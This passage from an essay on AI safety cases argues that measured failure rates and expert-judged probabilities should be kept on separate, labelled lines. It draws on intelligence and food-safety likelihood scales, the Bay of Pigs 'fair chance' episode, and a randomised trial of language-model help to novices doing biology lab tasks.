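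The essay also rests on the political premise that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification reasonable people could accept, and that a guess cannot provide one, even when it is expressed as a precise number.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism does not apply to most of the numbers in a safety case. In their new preface, they endorse numerical forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel of AI experts. In the original essay, they accept forecasts of AI milestones, where people can build up a relevant record, and do not object to companies using extinction forecasts for their own decisions.

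Their three tests also cast doubt on some estimates of risks other than extinction. The judged 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented cyber disaster, for example, lacks a close set of past cases, a tested theory, and forecasters with a relevant record. It is better supported than an extinction estimate only because some steps in the chain, such as criminals getting into a network, have happened many times. Breakthrough Journal has extended the suspicion of precise-looking figures from extinction to catastrophic risk in general. It recommends examining the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind the arithmetic, which is close to what a good safety case does anyway.

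The argument has a gap, because Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is a probability judgement about the same unprecedented event, and leaving out the number does not make it better founded. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. But in a safety case, the developer is asking to expose other people to a risk, so the burden falls on the developer. If nobody can justify an extinction probability of 10%, nobody can justify one of 1 in a million either, so a developer cannot use the lower figure to show that a system is safe.

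### "A fair chance"

The best-known argument for stating judged probabilities as numbers comes from the Bay of Pigs. Early in 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a CIA plan to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the Chiefs privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success but wrote in their report only that it had "a fair chance". David Gray, the general who drafted the report, expected readers to take this as "not too good", but President Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

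Many people would have made the same mistake. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* reports a Good Judgment poll in which people's readings of the phrase ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. It also gives the drafter's intended figure as 25%, not 30%, and without a written number, historians cannot be sure what the phrase meant.

In the original paper, which the State Department has published as *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, the Chiefs assessed two events separately. They were favourable about initial military success and gave ultimate success a "fair chance". They said ultimate success would need a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. Their view of the air operations assumed surprise and an accurate estimate of Cuba's air defences, and they warned that their opinion of the exiles' fighting ability came from second-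 and third-hand reports. They were assessing a landing near the town of Trinidad, but the exiles eventually landed elsewhere. After the landing area, air support and force size changed, the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* put the overall balance at "a marginal probability of success", a phrase no clearer than "fair chance".

The Chiefs left out the figure of 30%, which would have corrected Kennedy's impression of the odds. He would also have needed to know which event and which plan the figure described, and the Chiefs did supply much of that context.

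Friedman and colleagues also tested whether precise judgements contain real information, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They coarsened the participants' percentages to match common ways of speaking, dividing the scale into seven parts for the phrases that American intelligence agencies use, three for "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two for "we judge that". Coarsening consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the result did not depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons.

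This is good evidence for using numbers on questions like those in the study, such as whether a candidate will win an election. It is weak evidence on whether an expert can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, since 380 questions cannot test that. It also doesn't show that people who state numbers are well calibrated. In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* (2025), Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found them overwhelmingly overconfident. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly. Critics of numbers can cite this overconfidence, but Friedman could detect it, and show that training reduced it, only because the officials had given answers he could score.

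### Which claims should have a number

The two sides are mostly talking about different claims. If a model failed 3 times in 100,000 trials, nobody objects to the number, and the evaluator should report the counts and an interval for the failure rate. Evaluators should also give a numerical range for judgments that someone could later test, such as how much a new model helps a novice or how often a monitor misses an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are weak here because experts can build a track record on such questions and a trial can prove them wrong.

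Their objections are strong for a top-level claim about an unprecedented catastrophe. An evaluator may still need a probability there, to add the risk to others or to compare it with a numerical limit if a regulator has set one. The evaluator should give a wide range, state the scenario and main assumptions beside it, and say plainly that no record supports it. If the number is left out altogether, two reviewers can approve a phrase such as Anthropic's "very low" without discovering that they disagree about the risk.

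### How readers take words, ranges and caveats

David Budescu and colleagues have tested how people read the climate panel's scale, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Their largest study, published in 2014, covered more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Participants read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. One group could consult the table of definitions, and another saw the numerical range printed beside each phrase.

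People who saw only the phrases gave estimates closer to 50% than intended, even though the definitions were available. Printing the numerical range in the sentence brought their estimates closer to the official definitions and helped them distinguish between the phrases, but it did not remove the problem. If the same is true of safety cases, readers will take "very unlikely" to mean a larger risk than the writer intended. The participants were members of the public, and a regulator's staff may read more carefully, but careful readers can also misread such phrases, as Kennedy did.

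Evaluators may worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure, such as one for unemployment or migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying that the true value could be higher or lower. Both additions made the figure seem less certain. The range had little effect on trust in the figure or its source, while the sentence reduced trust somewhat more.

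Those experiments support printing ranges, but their figures came from official statistics and had fairly narrow ranges. A reader who sees a range as wide as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" may well trust the source less, and may be right to do so.

A range does not show why a judgement is uncertain. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide an analyst's confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how far reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. In one survey experiment, national security officials recruited through the National War College evaluated high-stakes decisions, and each part influenced their evaluations separately. In a second, inexperienced people from an online labour market made political forecasts and could also distinguish the three parts. These results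 show that readers can use the distinctions when someone lays them out, but not that their decisions improve as a result.

The same paper describes how this distinction decided whether the United States attacked a Syrian reactor in 2007. American analysts were virtually certain that the reactor, at al-Kibar, belonged to a weapons programme, but they could not find the programme's other parts. Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, therefore told President Bush that he had "low confidence" in the finding. Bush's policy allowed a pre-emptive strike only against an imminent threat, and he decided not to attack. A report that gave only the high probability would have left out the low confidence, which mattered most to his decision.

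### Three sets of rules

American intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It sets out seven bands of likelihood, each with two approved phrases. Analysts must not put a likelihood in the same sentence as a confidence level, which concerns the basis for a judgement. The National Intelligence University found that sentences combining the two had confused senior readers.

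Some of the directive's other requirements would also suit a safety case. Analysts must separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong, identify signs that would change their judgement, and say how the judgement differs from earlier ones. Anthropic, for example, should have explained its change from "very low" to "low" more fully.

Analysts do not always follow rules for expressing likelihood. Friedman and colleagues describe the 2017 intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, which listed the approved likelihood terms but used none of them in its main findings. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about the probability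 or about the quality of the evidence.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, goes further in asking for numbers. Its 2018 guidance tells assessors to list the sources of uncertainty and, as far as they can, express the combined effect as a probability or range. It also tells them to describe separately whatever they cannot quantify, and to state the assumptions on which the probability depends. This partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's concern, because readers can see that the figure holds only if those assumptions are true.

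The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is looser. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models), but they may use numbers, words such as "moderate", or a mixture. They also agree to leave a safety margin for uncertainty and to describe foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A developer can follow the code without showing which parts of an estimate came from counts and which from judgement.

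Evaluators who prefer words also have to say whose words they are using.

| Phrase | Climate panel | ODNI | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 66–90% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 5–10% |

A risk of 15% is "very unlikely" on ODNI's scale for American intelligence analysts, but too high for that phrase on the climate panel's and EFSA's scales. None of the three is much use for the small risks in a safety case. ODNI's lowest band starts at 1%, so it has no phrase for 1 in 1,000, and EFSA's scale has a single band for everything below 1%.

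### A trial with 153 novices

Biological misuse is a good test of any format because researchers have measured one part of the risk and have to judge the rest. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest trial so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, discussed earlier as a test of forecasters. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

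Of the 153 participants, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to the internet alone. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in summer 2025, without their safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

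The main measure was completion of all three core tasks.

| Group | Completed the core tasks | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models and internet | 4 of 77 | 5.2% | 1.4% to 12.8% |
| Internet only | 5 of 76 | 6.6% | 2.2% to 14.7% |

The success rate in the group using models was 0.79 times the internet group's rate, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant benefit, but it did not rule out that the models more than doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. Doubling the odds would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

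Other results were more favourable to the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the group with models completed the step. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks in the trial estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is still a measurement, but it depends more on judgement than the counts do, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished and because it relies on assumptions about how the tasks resemble one another.

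Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with language models and 12% without. If the true rate with models had been 27%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would happen about one time in a million. The forecast for the internet group was much more consistent with the result, because five or fewer successes among 76 people would happen about 9% of the time at a true rate of 12%. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model's help, but the trial cannot show that they were wrong about the ratio between the two rates, because their predicted ratio of 2.25 is inside the trial's interval.

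### Two lines for biological misuse

An evaluator could put Friedman and Zeckhauser's three parts of confidence beside each figure, along with the assumptions that ODNI and EFSA require. The table applies this to a safety case for a model released in late 2026. The measured column comes from the trial. The judged column is illustrative, and its panel, numbers and disagreements are invented.

| | Measured: help from mid-2025 models | Judged: help from late-2026 models (illustrative) |
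|---|---|---|
| Figure | Success rate 0.79 times that with internet alone (5.2% against 6.6%) | Success rate 3 times that with internet alone |
| Source | Randomised trial | Eight specialists, answering separately |
| Sample and conditions | 153 novices, eight weeks, equipped laboratory, no safety classifiers | No trial; the panel saw the 2025 trial and newer models' test scores |
| Interval | 0.24 to 2.62 (95% confidence interval) | 1 to 9 (90% range of belief) |
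| Assumptions needed to reach real use | Attackers resemble paid students; separate tasks stand for a whole project; the model is no more helpful than those of 2025 | Better test scores mean better help at the bench; attackers get round the safeguards |
| Strength of evidence | Good for these people and models, but few successes | Weak |
| Dissent | Counts suggest slight harm, pooled analysis a modest benefit | Two specialists say about 1, because manual skill is the obstacle; one says above 9 |
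| What would change it | A larger trial with the same models | A trial with the new model |

The row on real use needs the most care because some of the trial's conditions made the task easier than it would be for a real attacker, and others made it harder. Participants had a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But they had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate of frontier risk. An evaluator should say whether each difference probably raises or lowers the figure, and leave the size of the effect blank if nobody knows it.

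The evaluator has to label the interval for the measured failure rate as a statistical confidence interval and the interval for the judged probability as a range of belief. Without labels, they would look like the same kind of evidence.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that policymakers ask experts how strong the evidence is that a harm will occur, and then how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers show how much weight an expert puts on "don't know", which belief functions keep separate. When asked for a probability, two experts may both say "25%" even though one puts 0.996 of the weight on "don't know" and the other puts none there.

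Neither line in the table gives the probability of an epidemic. To estimate that, the safety case would also need lines for how many people would try, whether they could obtain materials, and what would happen after a release. Nearly all of these would be judgments, like the expert forecasts of outbreaks in 2028. Listing them separately shows how little of the whole risk the trial measured.

### What one figure hides

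The trial's success rate with the internet alone was 6.6%, and the panel thinks the new model would triple it. Suppose the evaluator multiplies the two and reports in the safety case that about 20% of novices could complete the core tasks with the model's help. The multiplication is legitimate, and a regulator may need the result. But if the 20% figure appears beside a citation of a randomised trial with 153 people, many readers will assume that somebody measured it.

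Now suppose another developer runs a new trial with its own model, and 30 of 150 novices succeed. Its safety case also reports 20%.

| | 20% from a new trial | 20% from the old trial and a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 14% to 27% (95% confidence interval) | 5% to 77% (90% range of belief) |
| Chance that the true rate is above 25% | About 8% | Nearly 40% |

The figures in the second column come from treating the old trial's interval and the panel's range as independent lognormal distributions of belief. The 8% in the first column is based on an even spread of belief before the trial. Other reasonable assumptions would change the figures somewhat, but not the contrast between the columns. A regulator with a 25% limit might well approve the first model and ask for more evidence on the second, but it could not distinguish them from the 20% figure alone.

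A merged figure also hides which research would help. If the developer repeated the 2025 trial with enough people to make the 6.6% exact, the new model's success rate could still be anywhere from 6.6% to 59%, according to the panel's range. A trial with the new model would replace the panel's estimate with a measurement. Someone who sees only the 20% and a mention of 153 participants might reasonably think the next step is a larger version of the 2025 trial.

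The same problem arises when the evaluator updates the safety case. If next year's figure is 30%, readers will want to know whether novices did better in a laboratory or the specialists became more worried, and they can check this if the measurement and the judgement are on separate lines. The evaluator can still give the combined figure for anyone who has to compare it with a limit, as long as it comes after the lines it was calculated from and is labelled "judged", since a figure that depends partly on judgement is not a measurement.

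Developers can also merge the measured and judged lines without doing any arithmetic. If a developer's safety case for a late-2026 model cites only the trial's finding that language models made no significant difference, the developer has filled in the judged line by assuming that the new model helps novices no more than the mid-2025 models did. This assumption may be true, but the trial did not test it, and readers can challenge it only if the developer writes it down.
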